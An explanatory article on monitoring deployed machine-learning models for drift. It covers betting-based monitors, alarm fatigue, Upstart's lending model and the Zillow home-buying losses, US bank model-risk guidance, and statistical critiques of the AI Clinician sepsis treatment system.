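In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) handles late changes by splitting the first dollar among gamblers who start at different times. The one who starts at case t gets 1 / (t(t + 1)) dollars, so the first three get 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These stakes add up to $1, and a combination of fair bets is still fair, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. A gambler who starts when the drift does has lost nothing before it. But the one who starts at case 1,000 has only about a millionth of a dollar, and would have to grow it about 20-million-fold to reach $20 alone.

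Farran's monitor, PITMonitor, uses these bets to check for changes in calibration. PIT stands for probability integral transform, which is the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome or any lower one. If a model gives an 80% probability to a hospital stay of six days or less, and the patient stays exactly six days, the PIT is 0.8. The PITs of a well-calibrated model spread evenly between 0 and 1. If patients start staying longer than the model predicts, too many PITs are close to 1.

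The monitor works as follows:

1. When an outcome arrives, calculate its PIT.
2. Rank this PIT among all those so far and convert the rank into a number p between 0 and 1. If calibration hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and find the share of earlier p values in the bin that contains the new one. Multiply this share by 100 to get e(t). For example, a bin with 3% of the earlier values gives a multiplier of 3. Each bin starts with a count of one, so that none is empty.
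4. Add the new gambler's stake to the total and multiply: M(t) = e(t) × (M(t − 1) + 1 / (t(t + 1))), starting from M(0) = 0.
5. Raise a flag when M(t) reaches 20.

PITMonitor compares a model's calibration only with its own past, so it doesn't detect poor calibration that has stayed the same since monitoring began. It can, however, flag an improvement. If a hospital corrects an error in its records and the model's probabilities become more accurate, the PITs change too. Staff have to compare the PITs from before and after the change to find out whether calibration improved or worsened.

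Farran tested the monitor on artificial data in 10,000 runs, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The table compares the monitor with two of the seven standard detectors in the study, both based on prediction errors. Delays are averages, measured in cases. The local change affected only some kinds of input at first and then spread to more.

| Monitor | Runs with a false alarm | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, local change |
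|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |

PITMonitor and ADWIN detected the change in every run where they hadn't already raised a false alarm. HDDM_A missed the local change in over 40% of runs. Four of the other detectors raised false alarms in about 90% or more of runs. However, Farran used the default settings for all seven, and tuning might have helped.

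ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure here. Farran argues in PITMonitor's favor that ADWIN's low false alarm rate applies to 2,500 cases and isn't guaranteed for longer periods. If ADWIN's false alarms continued at the same pace, about one run in six would have had a false alarm after 50,000 cases, whereas PITMonitor's 5% limit would still hold. Whether that limit is worth a longer delay depends on how long the monitor will run and how serious a false alarm would be.

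The guarantee requires the PITs to be independent and to follow the same distribution until the change. A seasonal pattern in a hospital's data would break this assumption. PITMonitor can also respond slowly after a long stable period, because its bins contain so many old values that new ones hardly alter the bets. As the new PITs join the set used for ranking, they also begin to look normal.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

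A flag for changed calibration doesn't show whether a model makes more mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model's risk (its average loss, such as the error rate) has risen too far. The method needs some true labels, but it also uses unlabeled cases to reduce chance variation.

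1. Before deployment, use labelled cases to calculate an upper limit on the model's normal risk.
2. At each step after deployment, obtain a few labelled cases and a larger number of unlabelled ones. The main experiments used one and 15.
3. Use a second model to predict the labels of all these cases. Count how often the deployed model disagrees with these predicted labels, which gives an apparent error rate.
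4. Correct the apparent error rate on the unlabelled cases by adding the difference between the true and apparent error rates on the labelled ones.
5. Average the corrected estimates from all steps so far to get the running risk. Calculate a lower limit that remains valid however often someone checks it.
6. Raise a flag if this lower limit exceeds the upper limit from before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance.

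Suppose the apparent error rate over many steps is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 14% on the labelled ones, whose true error rate is 20%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%. Corrected estimates are right on average even if the second model is bad, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. A bad second model makes the estimates more variable, so the method also uses past steps to adjust how much it relies on that model.

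In one experiment, the deployed model classified small photographs while the researchers gradually added noise. Its running risk passed the acceptable limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised a flag at about step 760, and a monitor that used only labels raised one at step 800. A monitor without labels raised no flag. At one label per step, prediction-powered monitoring needed about 160 labels after the risk became too high, 40 fewer than the labels-only monitor.

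Another experiment monitored a language model answering questions, with harder questions added from step 200. The running risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised a flag at about step 500, and the method using labels alone did so at about step 530. Better predicted labels led to earlier flags, with the average falling from step 509 with the weakest labelling model to step 450 with GPT-4.1.

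These improvements are useful but modest. The main experiments allowed a lifetime false alarm probability of up to 25%, and a limit of 5% would have made every monitor slower. In a separate test with a target of 15%, false alarms stayed below that level.

The running average can also hide a recent problem. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 steps, then the rate jumps to 20%. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the running average takes another 1,000 steps to reach the 15% threshold, even if the error rates are known exactly. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to detect lasting deterioration, so a hospital that needs to know about a bad week would have to add a monitor for recent cases.

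### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

The mental health example shows what a lower false alarm limit costs when the bets begin at the same time as the drift.

| Lifetime false alarm limit | Flag at | Average checks before a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4 | 70 |
| 5% | $20 | 140 |
| 1% | $100 | 220 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 320 |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit adds only about 106 checks, because the gambler's money grows exponentially when the model is getting worse. The size of the drift matters more. If precision fell only half as far, to 0.735, a gambler betting on that drop would need about 530 checks to reach $20.

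Two other papers compare betting with more common methods. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests them on systems in which one AI model grades another's answers. In runs without drift, a z-test repeated on the most recent cases raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one data set and 67% on the other, compared with 3% for betting. Page-Hinkley, a method related to CUSUM, kept false alarms under control after calibration but missed a subtle change. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting monitor raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

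*What Changed?* also points out that the guarantee ends at the first alarm. If staff then reset the monitor, it has a new chance of raising a false alarm. To keep the lifetime limit at 5%, they could allow 2.5% for the first period, 1.25% for the second and so on, by raising flags at $40 in the first period and $80 in the second.

A lifetime limit on false alarms isn't always necessary. If investigating a flag takes an hour, a bank may prefer a control chart that produces one false alarm a year and detects changes sooner. A stricter limit makes more sense if each flag means switching off or retraining the model.

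### Alarm fatigue

False alarms take time to investigate, and they may also lead people to stop responding to real alarms. Suppose a weekly check has a false alarm rate of 5% and an 87% chance of detecting a harmful change in the week it occurs. If such a change happens once every two years, only about one flag in seven will be correct.

Engineers appear to learn to ignore such monitors. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, one engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and others described silencing them. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 people who work on these systems. Participants complained about noisy drift alerts, fatigue from false alarms and the difficulty of setting thresholds. Both studies rely on self-reports, so they don't show how many real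 problems engineers missed by ignoring alerts.

Hospital studies have measured how staff respond to alarms about patients, though not about stale models. *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used video from a children's hospital and found that nurses responded more slowly after more alarms that needed no action. The study was exploratory and too small to adjust for several other influences at once. In a later study at a children's hospital, fewer than 1% of alarms required action and the average response took more than ten minutes, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Slow responses may have been reasonable when nearly every alarm was unimportant, but staff could easily respond just as slowly to the alarms that mattered.

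*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) examined two possible causes of fatigue: having too many alerts at once, and getting used to an alert over time. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians who received about 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccines. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The study found no decline over time in acceptance of six newly introduced reminders.

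The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. The earlier evidence that Ancker and colleagues cite is mixed. A review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, but in another study the response rate to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The results suggest that reducing repeated alerts may help more than changing how an alert looks. People who monitor a model could send one flag when an input changes and add later evidence to it, instead of sending a new flag every day until someone retrains the model.

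## Upstart's lending model: decisions whose outcomes arrive late

Random checks help when someone can find the correct label with extra work. A lender often can't, because it can't know today whether a borrower will still be paying in two years. Upstart, a US company whose model assesses loan applicants for more than 100 banks and credit unions, has this problem with most of its decisions. Upstart (2025) reports that over 90% of the loans involve no human intervention on its side.

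In an application to the US consumer finance regulator, Upstart (2020) says its model estimates an applicant's risk for each combination of loan amount and duration. The model uses these estimates to set the interest rate and the most the applicant can borrow. Each bank has its own minimum requirements, but the model can also reject applicants who meet them.

These personal loans typically run for three or five years, and a borrower may pay on time for two years before losing a job. Default comes three to five months after the first missed payment, according to Upstart (2026). A lender that wants to know how many of January's loans default within a year has to wait until the following January. At the pace of late 2025, Upstart's partners would make about 1.7 million more loans in the meantime.

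### The loans of 2021

In March 2022, David Chiaverini, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, downgraded Upstart's shares because borrowers were falling behind faster on the bundles of loans sold to investors in 2021 than on those from the three previous years (S&P Global, 2022). He added that the model had never been through a real recession. Two months later, investors sued the company, alleging that it had hidden the model's inability to account properly for the economy (Bloomberg Government, *AI Lending Platform Upstart Hit With Investor Suit on Stock Drop*, 2022).

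7investing's *Upstart missed its guidance for the Q3 2022* recounts that by November 2022, Upstart expected losses about 25% above its forecasts. The investment newsletter pointed out that this figure combined older loans, which were doing badly, with newer ones, which had higher interest rates and stricter approval and would probably do better than forecast. Dave Girouard, then chief executive, told investors that revenue had fallen mainly because the platform was handling fewer loans (Upstart, 2022). Upstart reported in its annual results that its conversion rate, the number of loans made divided by the number of genuine requests for an offer, fell from 24% in 2021 to 14% in 2022.

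Defaults can rise because a lender has attracted riskier borrowers, which is covariate shift, or because the same kinds of borrowers have more trouble paying, which is concept drift. On Upstart's podcast, *Leaders in Lending*, co-founder Paul Gu explains that his team wanted to separate the two causes after defaults jumped between mid-2021 and mid-2022. This work led to the Upstart Macro Index, which the company launched in March 2023 (Upstart, 2023).

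The index comes from a model that predicts late payment, default and early repayment for each month of a loan. The calendar month is one of its inputs, so the company can keep the borrowers the same and change only the month. If a group of borrowers has a predicted default rate of 8% in average conditions and 12% in a given month's conditions, the index for that month is 1.5.

According to Upstart (2026), the index has been above 1.0 since February 2022 and peaked at 1.68 in January 2024. If a lender priced loans for an index of 1.0 and the index averaged 1.5 during repayment, it would have about 50% more defaults than planned. The company acknowledges that it can't forecast the economy accurately, so recalibrating the model protects new loans but not those already made.

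The index fits the company's explanation of the 2022 losses but doesn't prove it. It counts anything that affects borrowers in the same month as an effect of the economy, unless the model's other inputs explain it. The index could therefore also have risen if a new advertising channel had brought in people with debts missing from their credit files. Its baseline may also be out of date, since by July 2026 conditions had been worse than "normal" for more than four years.

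The published history also makes the index look more timely than it was. Upstart calculated the values for 2022 afterwards, and until July 2026 it revised past readings every week as payments came in. For example, the reading for March 2026 went from 1.42 to 1.37, according to BriefGlance's *Upstart's UMI Holds Steady in April 2026 Amid Consumer Spending Pressures* (2026). In February 2026, Upstart (2026) also moved partial losses on past loans back to the date when the borrower first fell behind. Measuring the index's detection delay requires the readings as they stood at the time.

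### The summer of 2025

In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart received more than 2 million applications, the most in over three years, but its conversion rate fell to 20.6% from 23.9% in the previous quarter. At the earlier rate, the same number of applications would have led to about 69,000 more loans. Up to half a percentage point of the fall may have come from Upstart starting to include home loan applications in the denominator that quarter.

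Random variation among the roughly 2.1 million requests can't explain the rest, because it would typically move the conversion rate by only 0.03 percentage points. If chance contributed, it did so earlier, through the data the model used to estimate the risk of default.

In the *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Upstart's executives name two signals behind the change. The index had risen by almost 0.2 before falling back, which on an index of about 1.4 means roughly 14% more expected defaults. Borrowers were also repaying early more often. This usually signals financial health, but it leaves a lender with less interest to cover its defaults, so the model raised rates. It also refused more of the riskiest applicants and offered some people smaller loans.

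The company mainly said that the model had worked as intended. Girouard called the model's caution "a feature, not a bug" and said the company doesn't overrule it. But on the same call he said the model was "maybe overreacting", which he preferred to reacting too little. Gu, then chief technology officer, attributed part of the change to sampling error. He said Upstart has a lot of data, but its borrowers are still a small sample of the US population. He expected improvements made since the start of the quarter to halve the unwanted monthly variation in conversion that comes from calibration.

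Outside analysts were less satisfied. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the shares opened 14.8% lower the next day. John Hecht of Jefferies found the explanation "confusing" and at odds with the overall market. David Scharf of Citizens Bank wrote that such "bumps or misreads" made it less certain that the company could deliver the returns it promised. On the call, a JPMorgan analyst noted that competitors LendingClub and SoFi had increased their lending strongly in the same quarter.

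The company's two descriptions of its model, that it worked as designed and that it overreacted, are compatible because a model designed to respond quickly to new data will sometimes respond to noise. But the analysts were questioning the design, so saying that the model worked as designed is a weak defense.

But the critics' evidence is weak too. The competitors may have been too generous, and their new loans hadn't matured either. The index's quick fall after its summer rise doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because a three-year loan refused in August 2025 would have run until 2028, and by November 2026 the index was back up at 1.53. That month, Upstart (2026) said the economy was putting pressure on its near-term outlook. The index was 1.49 in December (Upstart, 2026).

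### Long and short data windows

Anyone who estimates current risk from past payments has to decide how many months to include. Using more months reduces the effect of chance but adds more data from before any recent change.

Suppose a lender has n loans with a payment due each month, and a share r of the borrowers miss it. If r rises by d each month and the lender averages the last w months, the typical error in its estimate of the current rate is

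√( r(1 − r) / (n w) + (d (w − 1) / 2)² ).

The first term is the error from chance, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is the error from lag, which grows with the window because the average reflects the middle of the window rather than its end. The table is based on an r of about 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. Errors are in percentage points.

| Window | Chance, 5,000 loans | Lag | Total error, 5,000 loans | Total error, 50,000 loans |
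|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 months | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 6 months | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 12 months | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With 5,000 loans, three months is the best of these windows, but a lender with 50,000 does better with one month. If the rate isn't changing, the lag disappears and 12 months is best for both. The lender can't know in advance which situation it is in.

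Large lenders have the same problem when they look at small groups. Gu wants the model to detect when trouble affects only federal employees, for instance, or only service-sector workers. A lender with 50,000 loans may have only 1,000 to federal employees. If 20 of those borrowers normally miss a payment in a month, chance alone moves that number by four or five, or more than 20%.

A lender can reduce the conflict by using years of data to rank applicants by risk and recent data to recalibrate the model to the overall default rate. The ranking probably changes slowly, while the default rate can change within months. Upstart's executives make a similar distinction between calibration and separation, which is how well the model tells good borrowers from bad ones. They reported that separation was at its best ever in the quarter when conversion fell, which suggests that any overreaction was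 in the calibration.

### What a lender can watch while it waits

The earliest sign of trouble in repayment is a missed payment. Suppose 2% of borrowers miss a payment for the first time in a given month. Half of them also miss the next one, 70% of those miss a third, and 85% of those never catch up. The expected share of defaults is then

2% × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.6%.

If first missed payments rise to 3%, the forecast rises to 0.9%, months before the defaults happen. But the forecast depends on the later steps staying the same. If a confusing new payment website makes people miss a payment by accident, most will catch up and the forecast will be too high. In a recession, fewer people may catch up than before, which would make the forecast too low.

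Lenders also compare loans by month of origination, always at the same age. The figures below are what an invented lender might see at the end of January for the previous year's loans, measured as the share of borrowers who have ever been 30 days late.

| Month of origination | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| July | 1.9% | 4.1% | Not yet known |
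| October | 2.6% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Each group is doing worse than the one before it at the same age. Yet the latest figures, 5.8%, 4.1% and 2.6%, seem to show an improvement, because newer borrowers have had less time to fall behind. A fast-growing lender has many new loans, so its overall rate of late payment can fall while its lending gets worse. Chiaverini's comparison of the 2021 loans with earlier ones avoided this mistake. The same kind of curve can show how many borrowers repay early.

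Comparing predicted and observed results in each score band helps explain a rise. In this example, the lender has 2,000 loans in each band and has predicted how many borrowers will be seriously late after six months.

| Predicted rate | Predicted number | Observed, case A | Observed, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| 3% | 60 | 78 | 62 |
| 6% | 120 | 156 | 174 |
| All bands | 200 | 260 | 256 |

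The two cases have almost the same total but probably different causes. In case A, every band is 30% worse than predicted, as one would expect if the economy had worsened for everyone. The model still ranks borrowers well, so the lender can recalibrate it. In case B, nearly all of the extra trouble is in the riskiest band. Raising every prediction by 28% would overcharge the safer borrowers, so the lender should find out what has changed in that band and perhaps stop lending there until it knows.

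The approval rate is available immediately, but it depends on both the model and the applicants. Gu acknowledged that in the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's marketing had reached people who were slightly less likely to be approved. A lender can separate the two effects by keeping a fixed file of old applications and running it through the current model every month. Any change in approvals for that file must come from the model. To detect changes in the applicants, the lender can score them with one fixed version of the model and compare the scores over time, for example with the population stability index.

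Label-free estimates of accuracy are less useful here, because a recession changes the risk of applicants whose details look the same as before.

### Outcomes exist only for approved loans

Missed payments, curves by month of origination and comparisons by score band all cover only people who received a loan. This is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

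The gap makes overestimates of risk harder to detect than underestimates. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15%. If the model predicts a risk of 8% for nurses on temporary contracts and the true figure is 20%, the lender will make the loans and eventually discover the error. If the model predicts 20% and the true figure is 8%, the lender will refuse them all and never see the repayments that would reveal the error. Retraining on newer loans won't help, because none of those loans went to these nurses.

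The same gap makes it hard to judge the model's decisions in the summer of 2025. Upstart (2026) reports that loans from the eight quarters before the fourth quarter of 2025 returned on average 7.09 percentage points more than US Treasuries. The newest of those loans were far from maturity, so part of that return must be an estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it supports only the decisions to lend. It doesn't show whether the people the model turned away in August would have been good borrowers.

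A lender can learn how refused applicants would have repaid by approving a small random sample of those it would otherwise refuse. If it would refuse 10,000 people and approves 2% of them at random, it makes 200 extra loans, each representing 50 of those applicants. Suppose the model predicted that 25% of this group would default, and only 30 of the 200 do. The observed rate is 15%, more than three standard errors below the prediction, so the model has overestimated the group's risk. If each default costs $5,000, the experiment costs $150,000, minus the interest from the 170 borrowers who repaid.

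The lender can reduce the cost by sampling more heavily near the limit, where changing a decision is most likely to be worthwhile. It might approve 5% of the applicants just above the limit and 0.5% of the riskiest. It then has to count each approved applicant from the first group 20 times and each from the second 200 times, or the results will mainly describe the safer applicants.

This approach has limits. A loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the lender. That is a good reason to exclude the riskiest applicants, although the lender then learns nothing about them. Smaller loans would also limit the harm, but they are easier to repay, so their default rate may not apply to loans of the usual size. The outcomes still take just as long to arrive.

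Random approval could also test a sudden tightening. In a quarter like Upstart's third quarter of 2025, a lender could keep the previous quarter's settings for a random 1% of requests and record what the new settings would have decided. With 2.1 million requests, this would produce roughly 700 loans that the stricter settings would have prevented. If about 10% of them defaulted, the margin of error on the default rate would be a little over two percentage points, small enough to show whether the tightening had avoided large losses.

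### Zillow's home purchases in 2021

The property website Zillow ran into a related problem when it used price forecasts to buy homes, which it renovated and resold. It learned the resale prices within months rather than years, but it could still buy thousands of homes before then. In the third quarter of 2021, according to its letter to shareholders, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it decided to close the home-buying program.

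A buyer in this position can overpay even if its estimates are right on average, because owners know their homes and can compare offers, and so are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Suppose many homes are each worth $300,000, and the model values a third of them at $285,000, a third at $300,000 and a third at $315,000. If the buyer offers these amounts, and 10%, 30% and 60% of the owners accept, it pays $307,500 on average. A lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Here the owners do the refusing, but they may later sell to someone else, and in most US states the price becomes public, so the buyer can check many of its rejected offers.

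The cause of Zillow's large losses is disputed. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. Two weeks earlier, it had paused new purchases and cited a backlog of renovations, which would also have delayed sales in a changing market. Investors who sued the company alleged that its managers had raised offers above the model's estimates to buy more homes. If that is true, even a perfect monitor of the forecasts would have missed the cause, and Zillow would have needed to compare its offers with the model's estimates.

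### What US bank regulators ask for

Banks that use a model like Upstart's have guidance on monitoring it. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011.

In the guidance, ongoing monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, market conditions or the relevance of the data may have changed. Outcomes analysis means comparing the model's outputs with what happened. If the differences persist beyond limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. It may also use an overlay, a correction that people apply to the model's output. Girouard's policy of never overruling the model is stricter than anything in the guidance.

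The same principles apply to models from outside companies, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret. A bank that lends through such a model should check for itself whether the model remains accurate and suitable. To do this early enough, it would need data such as monthly payment records and the score each borrower received at approval, in addition to final defaults.

The guidance lets each bank decide how often to check its models and how far defaults may exceed predictions, and it doesn't mention random approvals. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

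The April guidance covers conventional credit models, including those that use machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents. In November 2026, the OCC published a separate framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and agents. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework covers continuous monitoring and procedures for suspending a system, but likewise creates no new requirements.

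## The AI Clinician: recommending treatments that doctors rarely gave

Hospital records show what happened after the treatment a doctor chose, but not what would have happened after a different one, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A system that learns from these records has the least evidence about treatments doctors rarely gave, but it may still recommend them.

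The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and high doses of vasopressors can damage the heart. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so their doses vary a lot, which makes it possible for a system to compare the results of different doses.

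### How the system chose a dose

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, a method that works out from the outcomes of past actions which sequence of actions leads to the best result. Such systems usually learn by trying things out. Since that would be dangerous for patients, Komorowski and colleagues used existing records, an approach known as offline reinforcement learning. They proceeded as follows:

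1. They took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis at a Boston hospital, divided them into four-hour steps, and used 80% of them for training.
2. They described each patient at each step by 48 facts, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, from none to the highest quarter. Combining the two gave a grid of 25 possible actions.
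4. For each action in each state, they counted which states the patients moved to next, and turned the counts into probabilities.
5. They removed any action that doctors had taken fewer than five times in a state.
6. They gave a score of +100 for a patient who survived for 90 days and −100 for one who died, and used these scores to calculate the value of every remaining action. The system recommends the action with the highest value.

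The value Q of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)],

where T is the probability of moving to s′, R is the score received there, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. The factor γ, here 0.99, makes later results count slightly less. Suppose 70% of patients move to a state with a value of 80, 20% move to one with a value of 40, and 10% die. The action's value is then 0.7 × 0.99 × 80 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 40 − 0.1 × 100, or about 53.

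A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician's policy on records of 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospital units. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors in these units gave them 17% of the time.

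### Are the recommended doses rare?

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) challenged the system by looking at the doses it might give individual patients. One concern was that it would give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replied that the critics had built their own model, using only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. It also argued that the AI Clinician avoids rare treatments, because in 513 of the 750 states doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

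In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code and found many recommendations for treatments that doctors rarely gave. The table describes the 100 states in which doctors had least often taken the recommended action.

| | Recommended action | Doctors' most common action |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of decisions | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| Average number of records per state | 6.4 | 154.5 |
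| States in which it includes a vasopressor | 87 | 1 |

In 49 of these states, the recommended vasopressor dose was in the upper half of the doses doctors gave.

The two sets of figures are compatible. If the recommended action passed the 5% mark in 513 states, it fell short in the other 237, which could include 100 states with an average of 1.5%. But the replication contradicts the conclusion Komorowski and colleagues drew from their figure, that their system avoids recommending treatments doctors almost never gave.

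Counting states rather than records also makes rare recommendations look less common than they are. The 100 states in the replication are about 13% of all states but contain 26% of the training records, because they tend to be large. The rule that removes actions with fewer than five records is also weakest in large states, since five records are 10% of a state with 50 records but only 0.8% of one with 600.

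The 5% mark is itself a low standard. With about 13,700 training admissions averaging 14.4 steps each, a state has roughly 260 records, 5% of which is 13. If a fifth of such patients die, a mortality estimate based on 13 of them has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The replication can't show exactly what the original model recommended, because it clustered the patients again and got different states. Repeating the clustering can change the recommendations a lot. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar system with 100 states, then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. On average, the new versions matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices. A developer could train several versions and flag any patient for whom they recommend very different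 doses.

A rare recommendation may still be right. In the same reply, Komorowski and colleagues defend the system's greater use of vasopressors by arguing that an algorithm may find new or infrequent treatment patterns. They cite a randomized trial in which giving a vasopressor early brought septic shock under control more often. The trial is relevant to patients in shock, but much less so to those with normal blood pressure.

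### Six survivors out of six

Ji and colleagues looked closely at one rare recommendation, made for a state with 632 records. Patients in this state had mostly normal readings and a slightly raised white-cell count. The system recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours and a moderate dose of vasopressor. Doctors had most often given 30 ml, just enough to keep the drip line open, and no vasopressor.

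| Action | Patients | Survived | Died | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the system | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Most common among doctors | 161 | 148 | 13 | 92% |

Suppose the two actions are equally good, so that every patient has a 148 in 161 chance of surviving. The probability that six patients in a row survive is then

(148 / 161)⁶ ≈ 0.60.

The perfect record that made the recommended action look better would therefore occur 60% of the time even if it had no advantage.

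The recommended action could also be much worse. If its mortality rate is m, the probability of six survivors in a row is (1 − m)⁶, which doesn't fall to 5% until m reaches about 39%. At a one-sided 95% limit, six survivors are therefore compatible with a mortality rate of more than a third. Ruling out a rate as high as the common action's 8% would take 36 survivors in a row.

The AI Clinician's formula for Q has no term for the number of patients, so once an action has passed the minimum of five records, an estimate based on six patients counts as much as one based on 161. A doctor who sees only the recommended dose can't tell these cases apart, and a flag showing the number of precedents would help.

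One of the patients in this state was recovering well from recent heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had already reduced or stopped the fluids and vasopressors she had received after the operation, and later gave her drugs to remove fluid. The system recommended starting larger doses again. According to Ji and colleagues, this would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs, and there were already signs of it on her scans.

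### Choosing the best of many estimates

A noisy estimate for a single action chosen in advance is as likely to be too low as too high. But the AI Clinician picks the action with the highest estimate out of up to 25, which favors actions whose patients happened to do well.

In a hypothetical state, one common action has a mortality of 8%, and five rare actions have six records each. If the true mortality of every rare action is also 8%, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them has a record in which all six patients survived. A system that picks the action with the highest observed survival rate will then almost always recommend a rare action, although it is no better than the common one.

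Now suppose that every rare action is worse and kills 20% of patients. Each has a 26% chance of a perfect record, and the chance that at least one of the five has one is

1 − (1 − 0.26)⁵ ≈ 78%.

In most such states, the system would recommend a treatment that kills more than twice as many patients as the usual one. This would happen less often with more records for each action, because a long run of lucky outcomes is less likely than a short one.

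Overestimates caused by luck also spread from state to state. The formula values an action partly by V(s′), the value of the best action in the next state. If a few lucky patients make V(s′) too high, the formula also overvalues the actions that lead to s′.

The results of Gottesman and colleagues are consistent with this. On their scale, the doctors' policy had a value of about 30, and a value of 50 would have meant that no patient died. The model they trained on the training records estimated the value of its own policy at about 70, which would have required every patient to survive and leave intensive care much earlier than usual.

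### Reasons missing from the records

Doctors who choose an unusual dose normally have a reason, which may not be among the 48 facts in the model. The six patients might, for example, have come straight from planned surgery, which doctors mainly offer to people healthy enough to survive it. Such patients may need a vasopressor for a few hours and then recover quickly. Their survival would be weak evidence for giving the same dose to someone with an infection. Ji and colleagues did not investigate why the six received that dose, but they note that the model lacked information about surgery and about some serious illnesses, including lung cancer.

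This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when an analysis leaves out something that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In intensive care, it often makes treatment look harmful, because the sickest patients receive the most treatment and are the most likely to die. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, point out that this happens whenever a state mixes patients who are more and less severely ill. The table shows an invented example of such a state.

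| Patients | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 18 of 100 (18%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups, but a model given only the last row will recommend against it. A larger database would not help, because data from a million patients with the same pattern would lead to the same wrong recommendation.

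Gottesman and colleagues found a similar error in practice. Their system tended to recommend very little treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had been treated aggressively, and many had died. The algorithm therefore ranked minimal treatment, which doctors almost never gave these patients, above treatments with known bad results.

Confounding can therefore lead a system to recommend either too much treatment or too little. A low count of precedents shows that doctors usually avoided an action, and someone with medical knowledge then has to work out why.

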